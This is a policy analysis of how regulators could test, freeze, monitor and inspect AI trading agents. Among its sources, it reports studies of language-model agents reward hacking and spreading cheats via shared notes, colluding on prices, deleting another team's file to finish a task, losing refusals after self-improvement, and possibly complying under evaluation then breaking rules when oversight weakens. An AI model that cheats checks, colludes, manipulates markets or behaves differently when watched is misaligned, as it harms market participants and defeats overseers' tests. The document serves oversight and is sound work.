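Another of the Bank's methods may be more useful for a design duty. Breeden described exercises in which financial firms say how they would respond to a crisis, then respond again once they learn what the others did. A supervisor could adapt this method to software by having firms submit their agents to one shared simulated market. The agents would face realistic rivals, and the exercise could reveal collusion or herding among agents that had each passed tests on their own. Firms would worry about secrecy, but the supervisor could run an agent without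 seeing its source code.

Regulators' sandboxes help firms innovate and give officials experience, but taking a trading agent through one does not prove that it won't manipulate markets or collude. In the UK's Digital Securities Sandbox, firms issue and trade real digital securities under modified rules and with limits on size. In a Bank of England speech, Sasha Mills described plans to test stablecoins there for settling trades. The Financial Conduct Authority has also opened schemes in which firms can experiment with AI or prepare to use it in live services.

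The EU's AI Act shows how the law might treat the result of a simulated-market test. Firms that take part in an AI sandbox under the Act can get an exit report, which authorities must take into account favourably when they later assess the system. A firm that follows the sandbox's plan and guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to others. A similar rule would be sensible for trading agents, so that passing a test would speed up approval but not excuse manipulation.

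### What a defensible standard would contain

Validating the test itself is probably the most important requirement. Before examining a firm's agent, the tester should run known manipulators in the same market: a scripted spoofer, an agent trained like Byrd's unguided one, and a pair of agents that have learned to hold back from competing. If they make no money, the market is too hard to manipulate for the test to reveal anything. If they profit and the recogniser doesn't flag them, the recogniser is inadequate. The tester should also run an honest market-making program, which should pass. Nigmatulin and colleagues validated their benchmark in a similar way, using simulators whose responses they knew in advance.

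The tester also has to run the agent with its order limits off, because limits can guarantee a clean result, as they did for Sonnet's self-trading. Nandi and colleagues proved that caps on quantity can do the same. If a cap stops an agent from displaying more than twice the typical quantity, an alarm set at three times the typical quantity can never go off. The tester still has to run the agent with the limits on, because the firm will use it that way.

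Other parts of the standard follow from the weaknesses described above:

| Weakness | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Simulators respond differently to the same orders | At least two simulators of different kinds, with published measurements of how prices respond both to trades and to cancelled orders |
| The firm can choose harmless traders | The regulator or exchange sets the mixture, including traders who read the book and rivals who retaliate |
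| Rare conditions never come up | An adversarial search of a stated size, within realistic limits |
| Runs are not independent | A minimum number of distinct market days, and a stated upper limit on the rate of manipulation |
| Firms over-fit or keep trying | Scenarios drawn after the firm hands over the agent, and a count of all attempts |
| The live market differs from the simulated one | A small launch, with a comparison of live and simulated behaviour |

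Most of this is specific enough for an engineer to build. An acceptable rate of manipulation is the hardest part to specify, because a regulator would have to put a number on something the law forbids entirely. Aviation and drug regulators accept such numbers, and a trading regulator could describe its own as a limit on what the test can detect, not as permission to manipulate.

Test results would be fairly easy to verify. If the tester keeps the agent, the software and the random numbers, an inspector can rerun any session and should get the same orders. This is harder when a deployer uses a language model over the internet, because the provider may change the model, but the tester can save each reply. Nandi and colleagues could replay every language-model session exactly from saved replies.

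Exchanges could enforce testing by refusing orders from any agent without a valid pass. Testing would be hardest for small firms to afford, since they could not easily build two simulators and a set of trained manipulators. A shared facility, run by an exchange or a supervisor and funded by fees, would spread the cost. But a mistake in one of its simulators could let the same kind of manipulation through at every firm, which is another reason to have two.

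A firm whose agent passes the simulated tests should be allowed to launch it under tight limits, and to raise those limits as the agent builds a record in live trading. Like a low recogniser score, a pass should not be a defence if the agent later manipulates the market.

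## Agents that keep learning after approval

A test result applies only to the version of the agent tested, and many agents change soon afterwards because firms want them to keep up with the market.

A firm can retrain its agent on a schedule, for example every night on the latest orders and prices. It can also let the agent learn online, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its policy) while it trades. An agent built on a language model can change without new weights if it saves notes on past trades and reads them before the next decision. The language model's provider may also alter the model.

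An agent that never changes can still begin to manipulate the market when market conditions change. Suppose a market maker always bids for 100 shares at the best price and offers shares whenever the order book is buy-heavy, which in the Nasdaq model means an imbalance above 1/3. When other traders show 300 shares on each side, its bid raises the imbalance from zero to 100/700, or 0.14. If they show only 50, the same bid raises it to 100/200, or 0.5. The agent's own order then makes the book buy-heavy, which attracts buyers, and the agent sells to them.

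### How a restriction wears off

Hall urged firms to keep reinforcing the rules because a neural network can lose what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the same weights affect behaviour in many situations.

Suppose a network's score for showing a large sell order is *a* in ordinary markets and *a* + *b* in a thin market just before the close (a "thin close"), where the order would mislead other traders. A small order always scores 0. After the original training, *a* is 5 and *b* is −9, so the softmax formula gives the large order a probability of 99.3% in ordinary markets and 1.8% in thin closes. The firm then retrains the agent for months on ordinary markets, where large orders are profitable and don't mislead other traders, and *a* rises to 9. This raises the large order's score in a thin close to 0 and its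 probability to 50%, although the agent has not encountered a thin close since it was tested. Developers can reduce this problem by mixing thin closes from the original training into every later round.

Rivals can also undo a restriction. An agent trained against fixed opponents learns to compete, but if it keeps learning from live trading, real rivals can teach it to hold back. In the earlier example with two speculators, suppose the rival buys 3,000 shares whenever the agent has just held back, and 4,000 otherwise. The agent earns $180 a period if it always holds back and $160 if it always buys 4,000, so it learns to hold back. Hall mentions this risk, calling it "opponent shaping".

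*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how restrictions weaken in language-model agents that improve themselves. One coding agent at first refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and saved strategies from them. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused only 54.4%, although its weights had not changed. Safety also declined gradually over 200 training steps in other models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves.

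The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which an agent could see which of its past actions had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of them, the leading models at the time repeated what had worked at the expense of the user or the business. One service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested. A trading agent could draw a similar lesson from notes showing that its best trades followed large cancelled orders. None of these agents traded, so the figures don't measure how quickly a trading agent would lose its restrictions.

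### 250 versions a year

Retraining an agent after every trading day produces about 250 versions a year. If a full test of 10,000 simulated days takes three days, one set of computers can test only about 120 versions a year. Three sets could keep up, but each version would start trading three days late, after newer ones had already been trained. An agent that learns during the day keeps changing, so it never has a finished version to test.

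The firm could run a shorter test each night. In two hours it could simulate about 280 days, and a clean result would put an upper bound of about 1.1% on the daily rate of manipulation, compared with 0.03% for the full test. The shorter test would detect a large change in behaviour but could easily miss a small one.

### Freezing the agent

The simplest duty is to leave the agent unchanged until its next full test. An inspector could verify this with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the agent's files that changes if they do. For a language-model agent, the fingerprint must cover the prompt, saved notes and tools as well as the weights. AI medical devices are generally locked after authorisation, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) in *AEGIS*.

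Freezing an agent's policy prevents forgetting and opponent shaping, but it doesn't stop a market maker's bid from tilting the order book when the book is thinner. It can also make an honest agent perform worse. A market maker with an outdated volatility estimate will set its spread too narrow and lose money, or too wide and give customers poor prices. Firms could avoid some of this by freezing the policy and letting a conventional program update a few inputs, such as the volatility estimate.

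### Retesting after a material change

EU rules already require firms to review material changes. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, interprets that term in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which calls for a new test whenever a change "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of a firm's trading software. The briefing lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider retesting, and warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

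The briefing is not binding, and its definition is hard to apply to nightly retraining. Almost any retraining "may alter the behaviour", so a strict reading requires a full test after every update, or 250 a year. A looser reading lets the firm decide which updates need testing. A workable rule would have to specify what to measure, such as the agent's weights, its behaviour in fixed test scenarios or its live trading statistics.

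| Example | Change in weights | Behaviour in fixed scenarios | Live trading statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer reorders the network's neurons, which affects no decision | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| The agent forgets its restriction in thin closes | Depends on the limit | Alarm, if thin closes are scored separately | Alarm only after a thin close |
| New notes weaken a restriction | Missed | Alarm, if the test includes the notes | Alarm only after behaviour changes |
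| The order book becomes thinner | Missed | Missed | Alarm |
| Bad news makes every market maker cancel more | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |

Weights are the worst of these measures. If an agent always takes the highest-scoring action, and two actions score 2.00 and 2.01, a tiny change to one weight can reverse its choice, while a much larger change to other weights may have no effect.

Fixed scenarios are better, but the average change across them can be misleading. Suppose the firm compares the old and new versions in 1,000 scenarios, five of which are thin closes. It treats a change as material if the probability of showing a large order moves by more than 2 percentage points on average. In the forgetting example, the probability rises by 48 points in thin closes but by less than 1 point elsewhere. The average is about 0.9 points, so the new version passes. The rule should therefore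 set a limit for each group of scenarios.

Live statistics are the only measure that detects the effect of a thinner market on an unchanged agent. In the example, the agent's share of the best bid rises from a quarter to two-thirds. But live statistics reveal a problem only after the agent has traded, so they work better as an alarm than as a condition for release.

A legal definition of material change could combine these measures. Any change a person makes to the reward, action space, inputs or range of markets would be material, and an inspector could find it in the code. A learned change would be material if it exceeded the limit in any group of scenarios.

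### Agreeing changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices include a plan for future changes in their application to sell the device. If FDA approves the plan, changes that follow it need no new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts: the changes the maker intends, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The 2025 guidance that replaced it keeps this structure.

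In one of the 2024 guidance's examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software and release the update if it raises fewer false alarms and detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original version. If the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new approval to advertise that ability, because the plan did not cover it.

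The guidance permits automatic updates and suggests that makers set boundaries for them. If an update fails its test and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and withhold the update. Makers should also consider when to return devices to an earlier version. A maker that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

The most useful idea for trading is to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. Suppose an agent's manipulation score rises by 0.001 after each trading day, and its plan allows a rise of 0.005. If the firm compares each version only with the previous one, every version passes and the score rises by 0.25 in a year. If it compares them with the version that last passed the full test, the agent fails on the sixth day. Afdideh and colleagues tested a comparison with a fixed baseline on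 software that predicts sepsis. One update still detected 70.2% of cases, above the minimum of 66%, but the system sent it for review because the original had detected 72.3%. The researchers created this decline deliberately, so the result shows only that the rule works as intended.

A plan for a trading agent might allow nightly retraining on the last 60 days of data plus a fixed set of thin closes, but no changes to the reward, markets or order limits. The agent would not learn during the day. Each new version would have to pass the short test and stay within the scenario limits, and the firm would run the full test every quarter. An inspector could check the fingerprints and test records of all 250 versions.

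Few makers of medical devices have used such plans so far. Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 had one, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how software that helps diagnose a lung disease was updated under a plan. The updated version had to meet the original's accuracy targets on patients who were not in the training data.

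The precedent is weaker for trading for two reasons. Doctors can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, but a recogniser's score is only an estimate. Also, the FDA approves many devices before sale, but EU and US financial regulators do not generally approve trading algorithms. A new law would have to give a regulator or an exchange the power to approve them, and specify how detailed a plan must be. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies the lack of such detail requirements as a gap in a similar exception in the AI Act.

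### Limits that training cannot change

Order limits in separate software still apply when an agent loses its learned restrictions through further training. ESMA expects firms to have "hard blocks" that traders cannot override, even by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Risk and compliance staff must take part in any change to these blocks. A design duty could extend this to learning agents by forbidding any training process from altering the limits.

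The limits can become outdated. If the typical quantity at the best price falls from 300 shares to 50, a cap of 600 shares goes from twice that quantity to twelve times it. The firm should therefore recalculate the cap from recent order books, leaving out the agent's own orders so that the agent can't raise its cap by showing more shares.

### Monitoring for drift

Live monitoring can detect changes that the tests missed. One suitable method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Each day, the firm takes the agent's average manipulation score, subtracts its average from the approved period and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the score normally varies. If the answer is *x*, then

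new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + *x* − 0.5)

and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold *h*. Suppose *x* is 0.2, 1.4, 0.3, 1.9, 1.6 and 1.5 on six successive days. The total goes from 0 to 0.9, 0.7, 2.1, 3.2 and 4.2. With *h* at 4, the alarm sounds on the sixth day, although the score was never as much as two standard deviations above normal.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays detection of a real change. The table gives approximate averages, assuming that days are independent and scores follow a bell curve.

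| Threshold *h* | Trading days between false alarms for one agent | False alarms a year across 500 agents | Days to detect a rise of one standard deviation | Days to detect a rise of half that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 1,050 | 6 | 17 |
| 4 | 338 | 370 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 938 | 133 | 10 | 38 |
| 6 | 2,570 | 49 | 12 | 51 |

Raising *h* from 4 to 5 cuts false alarms by almost two-thirds and delays detection of a large change by only two days. Small changes take much longer to detect, so an agent could manipulate the market for weeks in the meantime.

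False alarms would come in clusters, because a volatile week raises cancellations for everyone. An exchange could reduce them by comparing the agent with other market makers on the same day. The firm should not update the baseline from recent trading, because a slow decline would then look normal.

Firms can also monitor the market for changes. Afdideh and colleagues tested whether software could tell that a group of patients came from a different hospital. It often confused the two hospitals when given 25 patients, but with 500 it detected every change and raised no false alarms. The software checked only whether the patients' data had changed, not whether the same data now predicted a different outcome. A similar monitor for trading would detect a thinner order book but not a change in how traders responded to the same book.

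The duty must also cover what happens after an alarm. Returning to the last approved version can restore behavior the agent has forgotten, but if the market has changed, that version may have the same problem. The firm therefore needs a simple backup program that does not learn. Switching the agent off at once could also do harm, since many market makers might get alarms in the same volatile hour and all withdraw their quotes. It would usually be safer to cut the agent's order limits first and then hand over to the backup, but the firm should stop the agent immediately if the order checks fail or the agent is clearly manipulating the market.

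An inspector could test the whole arrangement on a copy of the system. The inspector would add orders from a scripted spoofer to the agent's record, a few more each day, and measure how long the firm takes to respond.

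## Firms that trade with language models they did not train

When a deployer buys access to a language model, the provider has already trained it, probably without considering order books. Duties on the rewards and markets used in training therefore cover little of what the deployer does.

### Who controls what

Providers usually train a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then reward it for replies that meet their standards for helpfulness and safety. Neither stage ordinarily rewards trading profit, so training has no profit term to which a penalty for manipulation could be added. The nearest equivalent is the goal that the deployer writes in the prompt.

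The deployer chooses the model. Some providers host their models and answer each prompt over the internet, while others publish the weights so that a deployer can run its own copy. The deployer also connects the model to tools, sets its permissions and controls what it remembers between decisions. It may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the deployer's own data or rewards.

| Design duty | Can the deployer meet it with a hosted model? | With its own copy? |
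|---|---|---|
| Penalise manipulation in the reward | Only if it fine-tunes | Only if it fine-tunes |
| Control the training market and opponents | Only if it fine-tunes | Only if it fine-tunes |
| Keep outside holdings out of the goal | Yes, in the prompt | Yes, in the prompt |
| Limit tools and orders | Yes | Yes |
| Test the agent in simulated markets | Yes, while the version is available | Yes |
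| Freeze the agent | Only if the provider keeps the version unchanged | Yes |

The prompt gives the deployer a good deal of control over the agent's strategy. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira had language models trade in a simulated stock market with an order book and found that they followed the roles in their instructions, such as value investor, trend-follower or market maker. But a prompt can also change an agent's conduct in ways its writer did not intend.

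### What a few words can change

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied two firms that sold competing goods and each left its pricing to GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, each agent read its cost, the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period, then set a price. The prompt made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. With a cost of 1 per unit, competition in this market leads to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

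The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two endings to the instructions. One ending told the model not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other suggested "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and included the information that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both endings, but the profitability ending produced much higher prices and profits close to the monopolist's. The models given the profitability ending already had the information that lower prices sell more, since they answered correctly when asked.

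Fish and colleagues also replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, then restarted the market at various points. The model then set substantially higher prices. In a later check with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, prices again rose above the competitive level.

A rule against prompts that ask for collusion would allow both endings, and a compliance officer would have no obvious reason to prefer either. A more useful rule would require the firm to test the model, prompt and notes together, and to treat a change in wording as a material change.

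Requiring a warning in every prompt wouldn't replace that test. Nandi and colleagues added a one-sentence conduct reminder to the instructions of their two market-making models. Without order limits, the reminder cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's sessions with self-trading from 10 in 30 to 2 in 30, with no detectable loss of trading. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely traded with itself even without the reminder. Adding it had no detectable benefit for Haiku and cut the quantity that the model both bought and sold by about a fifth. Haiku's sessions with at least one reply that the software could not read also rose from 4 in 360 to 45 in 360. The simulator treated such a reply as a decision to do nothing, which would leave old quotes standing in a live market.

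An agent's behavior may depend more on what it reads from other agents than on its instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could cheat on a task to pass an automatic check. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated.

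These tasks did not involve trading, but a firm could easily create the same conditions by letting its trading agents share notes on what worked. If one agent's notes describe a profitable run of cancelled orders, marking the entry "prohibited" may not be enough. The firm should move the entry to a record that inspectors can read but the agents can't.

### High profits from a fixed rule

The pricing results do not show whether the models colluded or just priced badly. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market and forced one agent in the copy to cut its price. For example, both firms might be charging 1.81 when the forced agent cuts its price to 1.63. If its rival also drops to 1.63 in the next period of the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, the rival is responding to the cut. A cartel needs such responses because without them each member gains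 by undercutting the others.

Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cuts. It matched them almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. This is consistent with the finding that notes about price wars raise prices, because an agent can avoid cutting its price for fear of a war that its rival would never have fought.

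In trading, agents that follow a fixed rule can look like a cartel even when there is no strategy behind the rule. In the earlier example of two speculators and a share worth 12 cents more than expected, suppose each agent always buys 3,000 shares, however much its orders move the price.

| Price rise per 1,000 shares bought | Competitive order | Cartel order | Agent's order | What it resembles |
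|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | A cartel |
| 2 cents | 2,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | Reckless competition |

In the second market, the two agents push the price up by the full 12 cents and earn nothing. Tran and Yu found this pattern in Qwen3-8B, a small model. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, it scored −5.10 in a thin market and 1.37 in a deep one. GPT-5.5 scored 0.04 and 0.01, so it traded almost exactly as competition predicts. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) gives another reason not to infer collusion from prices alone. It found that auction markets of language models reached the competitive outcome less reliably than markets of people.

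The remedy depends on the cause of the agent's behavior. If the agent ignores how far its orders move the price, the deployer can put that information in the prompt or choose another model. If the agent punishes rivals for competing, better information might make the collusion more effective.

A deployer that fine-tunes a model takes over part of the provider's role, and fine-tuning can produce much worse results than prompting. Tran and Yu trained a very small model to set prices against different rivals. The model learned a fixed markup near the competitive level when trained against copies of itself, but learned to charge about the monopoly price when trained against a rival that copied its last price. When the rival undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts, and in four of nine training runs this made undercutting unprofitable. These results support extending to fine-tuning the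 earlier rule that rivals simulated in training should not reward restraint or punish competition.

### Choosing the model

A deployer's choice of model is among the decisions that most affect an agent's behaviour. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

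| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Three of these models come from Google, and their rates run from 8.0% to 62.8%. A firm therefore can't rely on a provider's reputation, and switching to a cheaper model from the same provider could leave it with one that cheats more. A more capable model won't necessarily cheat less either, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear link between capability and attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models.

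None of this measures market manipulation. An agent that deletes a colleague's file to finish a task may be more willing to mislead other traders, but nobody has tested this. Vaid's agents responded strongly to a single example, so an agent could also misbehave rarely in Gray Swan's scenarios but often at a firm whose agents share notes.

Even so, choosing a model is a design decision, because the available models differ in ways that affect the risk and the deployer can compare them before launch. A rule could require the firm to run at least two models through the simulated-market tests, with its own prompt and tools, and to record why it chose the one it did. An inspector could repeat the comparison. A legal ceiling on the tracker's cheating rate would be a poor substitute, because it would make one company's private test a condition for trading and encourage providers to train their models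 to pass it.

If every firm chose the model with the best score, many agents would make the same mistakes at the same time. But markets with a mix of models can also be unstable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) compared 15 language models in simulated asset markets and found that they behaved very differently from one another, and that mixtures of them could produce large price swings without any outside shock.

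### Models that refuse to break the law

Providers could train models to refuse unlawful trades whatever the deployer asks. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this approach in *Law-Following AI*. They argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that reliably fulfil those duties. Such an agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law.

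O’Keefe and colleagues argue that leading models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. Earlier writers on the subject mostly expected engineers to translate a few legal rules into code. Agents built on language models do not need that translation, which removes one difficulty with Hall's idea of training on the rule book.

Sonnet gave an example of such a refusal when it was used as a test adversary. Nandi and colleagues described the surveillance rules to the model and asked for order schedules that would profit without triggering them. It replied that the task called for a spoofing schedule designed to evade surveillance, and offered to help with detection instead. But the prompt had stated its purpose openly. A dishonest deployer would split the scheme, asking one copy of the model to offer 5,000 shares at 100.02 and another to buy 500 at 99.99. Each request is ordinary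 by itself, and *Your Agent Says Yes* reports the same problem with screening requests one at a time.

A general model also knows very little about the firm. Suppose a fund manager tells it to buy 50,000 shares in the last five minutes of trading. An index fund may need this trade to match the closing price. A firm with contracts that pay it $10,000 for every cent the closing price rises may want the same trade, but for that firm it could be illegal. The model can tell the two cases apart only if it knows about the contracts.

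A firm that trains its own trading agent can leave its outside holdings out of the reward. A firm that uses a language model it did not train can leave them out of the prompt instead. If it includes them so that the model can refuse improper trades, it also gives the model a reason to make those trades. It would be safer to give the positions to a separate compliance program that checks the trading model's orders but cannot place any.

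Refusals can also hurt honest firms. If a model mistakes an urgent cancellation for spoofing and refuses it, the order stays in the market while the price moves against the firm. The model's provider would have to decide how many such mistakes to accept without knowing its customers' businesses.

It is also uncertain whether training can make a model's obedience last. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that it can, because a model might comply during evaluation and then break the law when oversight weakens. The coding agent stopped refusing many harmful requests after it saved notes on ordinary work, which suggests that a deployer could weaken a model's refusals by accident.

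O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with government agents, where legal immunities often protect officials from being sued. They say their proposal complements liability and is most useful where liability is weak. Trading firms have assets, licences and a regulator, so on that reasoning their agents are a less urgent case. Refusal training is still worthwhile because it stops the crudest requests at no cost to the regulator, but a firm should not be able to cite it as proof of compliance.

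### Versions, contracts and test access

A duty on providers would apply to the people who control training, and one improvement to a model could protect every firm that uses it. But a provider that also serves schools and hospitals can't reasonably certify how its model will behave in every order book. If it publishes the weights, it can't recall them and may never learn who uses the model to trade. A regulator may also have no power over a provider in another country.

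The EU's AI Act already imposes a more modest duty. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on those models documentation of their capabilities and limits. This could help a deployer choose a model, but the duty doesn't require anyone to test the model in a market.

For trading, the most useful thing a provider can do is keep the tested version available and unchanged. A deployer can detect changes to weights it holds by computing a digital fingerprint, but it cannot do this for weights on a provider's computers. It also cannot simply check that the same prompt still produces the same reply. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies of their markets with the same random seeds, models on their own servers gave matching replies in 94–98% of calls. Models reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23–45%, because the service does not guarantee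 repeatable output.

A firm can still detect some changes statistically. Suppose it sends the same 1,000 prompts every night, and 35% of the replies normally match the reference set. Chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than 3 percentage points, so a fall to 30% would suggest the provider had altered something. The firm would then have to test the agent again to find out whether the new version was more likely to manipulate the market.

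Contracts could make this less of a guessing game. A deployer could insist on:

- a named version that the provider may not alter, including any hidden instructions and filters around the model
- notice before the provider withdraws that version, with an overlap during which both old and new are available
- permission to run adversarial tests, which a provider's terms of use might otherwise treat as misuse
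- access for inspectors on the same terms as the firm

The overlap can be short. The language-model sessions in Nandi and colleagues' study cost $18.60 in total, or about 1.1 cents for each session of roughly 12 decisions. At that rate, testing a model over 10,000 full trading days with a decision every minute would cost about $3,600. Most of the study's sessions used Haiku, and a larger model would cost more. If each reply took two seconds and the firm ran 100 trading days at once, the test would finish in under a day. Building a suitable test market would take far more time and money than running the model.

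Small firms have little power to negotiate such terms, so a regulator would probably have to require them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, is a precedent. It requires a financial firm's contract with a technology supplier to include rights of access, inspection and audit when the supplier supports a critical or important function. Deciding trades would often count as such a function. However, the act is designed to keep services running, and a provider could meet every reliability target while replacing the model with one that behaves differently.

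Version control is hardest when a model needs an urgent security fix. If someone discovers a message that makes the model ignore its instructions, keeping the old version leaves every deployer exposed. The contract should let the provider fix the flaw at once and tell deployers, who would then lower their agents' order limits until they had tested the new version.

### What regulators have said

Officials have so far put the responsibility on the firm that uses the technology. EU trading rules already make a firm fully responsible for algorithms it buys. In a 2026 speech about companies that do not understand their pricing technology, Daniel Glad, a senior US antitrust prosecutor, said "'The model did it' is not compliance," as quoted by Fish and colleagues.

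The Bank of England touched on bought-in models in November, when it warned that advances in AI were deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". Its concern was stability, though. A rule that only made each deployer responsible for its own agent would still leave firms dependent on the same technologies and providers.

### Holding the deployer to its tools

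The simplest way to allocate duties would be to regulate only what the deployer lets the model do. A deployer can apply the order limits described earlier without the provider's help. Language models need further limits because they can use more than an order book. The deployer should prevent the agent from adding tools or giving itself access to another account.

A trading agent that can exchange messages with other firms could use them to collude. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) based a simulation on chats from litigation over the London silver price, in which traders at rival banks discussed moving the market. A small language model, acting as a trader, received requests to help push silver down and could reply to UBS as well as trade. A deployer can prevent collusion by message by giving the agent no way to send or receive such messages. An inspector could confirm this from the agent's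 list of tools.

Limiting an agent's tools would not by itself prevent it from raising a closing price with ordinary purchases, or from keeping its quotes wide because of a phrase in its prompt. The deployer can test for both even though it cannot retrain the model, so its duty should cover the whole agent, including the model it chose. If the provider will not keep a version fixed or permit the tests, the deployer can run a published model on its own computers, or use the provider's hosted model only to advise a person who places the orders.

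## What a supervisor could inspect, and what it would prove

Most of the safeguards described so far would be of little use if supervisors could not check them independently. Supervisors could demand six kinds of evidence, but no single kind is enough to show whether an agent will manipulate the market. In the table, "query access" means an inspector can give the agent observations and see its actions, but cannot see its code or weights.

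| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | What the firm trained the agent to maximise | What the agent learned | A software engineer |
| Action limits | Which orders cannot reach the exchange | Manipulation within the limits | Almost any supervisor, by sending test orders |
| Training data and logs | Which markets and rivals the agent met, and which settings the firm tried | Training runs missing from the records | A specialist who can repeat part of the training |
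| Trained weights | Whether the live agent is the one that passed the tests | Why the agent acts as it does | Anyone for the first, at best a researcher for the second |
| Query access | What the agent does in the situations tried | Situations nobody tried | A tester with a simulated market |
| Live order records | What the agent did | What it would do in other conditions | An exchange or market supervisor |

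### Why a lawful reward is not enough

Reading the reward code will expose some bad designs, such as a reward that includes contracts tied to the closing price. But a lawyer could have approved the reward from which Byrd's agent learned to spoof, because it contained only the agent's trading gains and a small charge for each message.

A correct penalty for manipulation doesn't prove that the agent learned the intended rule either, because it may have learned a different one that worked equally well in training. Suppose a firm penalises its agent for showing large orders in a thin market, and in nearly every training session the market is thin only after 3:50 p.m. The agent could learn to avoid showing large orders when the market is thin, or to avoid showing them after 3:50. Both rules earn the same reward in those sessions. But on the day after Thanksgiving, US stock exchanges close at 1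 p.m., and an agent that learned the second rule may show large orders in the thin market at 12:55.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains mathematically why ordinary training, which maximises the average reward, allows it. If one session in 1,000 closes early and the agent loses 40 points there by following the wrong rule, the average falls by only 0.04, so training does little to correct the rule. The paper proposes minimising the largest gap between the agent's reward and the best possible one. In the example that gap is 40, so the rare session has a large effect on training. The paper proves that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization. In its grid-world experiments, methods based on this objective were more robust than ordinary training but didn't always find the policy that minimises the largest gap.

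An inspector should therefore ask for the training sessions as well as the reward, and check that the sessions include days when a plausible but wrong rule would fail. The records should cover every stage of training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn to pursue one object and then another, and tries to predict from their training history how they will behave in unfamiliar settings. This research is at an early stage, so for now the records are mainly useful for deciding what to test.

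### Reading the policy itself

A digital fingerprint can identify an agent's weights, but interpreting them is much harder. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) still calls learned policies' lack of transparency a critical limitation.

Some policies are readable by design. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent to reach a goal while avoiding lava. Its policy was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Reading the tree was enough to show that the agent had not learned the task, and tests confirmed that it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. In the early-closing example, an inspector would find a branch that checks whether the time is after 3:50 and none that checks how thin the order book is.

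A tree that handles a full order book might need thousands of branches, and then nobody could read it either. In Hall's cautious design, a neural network finds signals and a conventional program trades on them, so at least the part that places orders stays readable.

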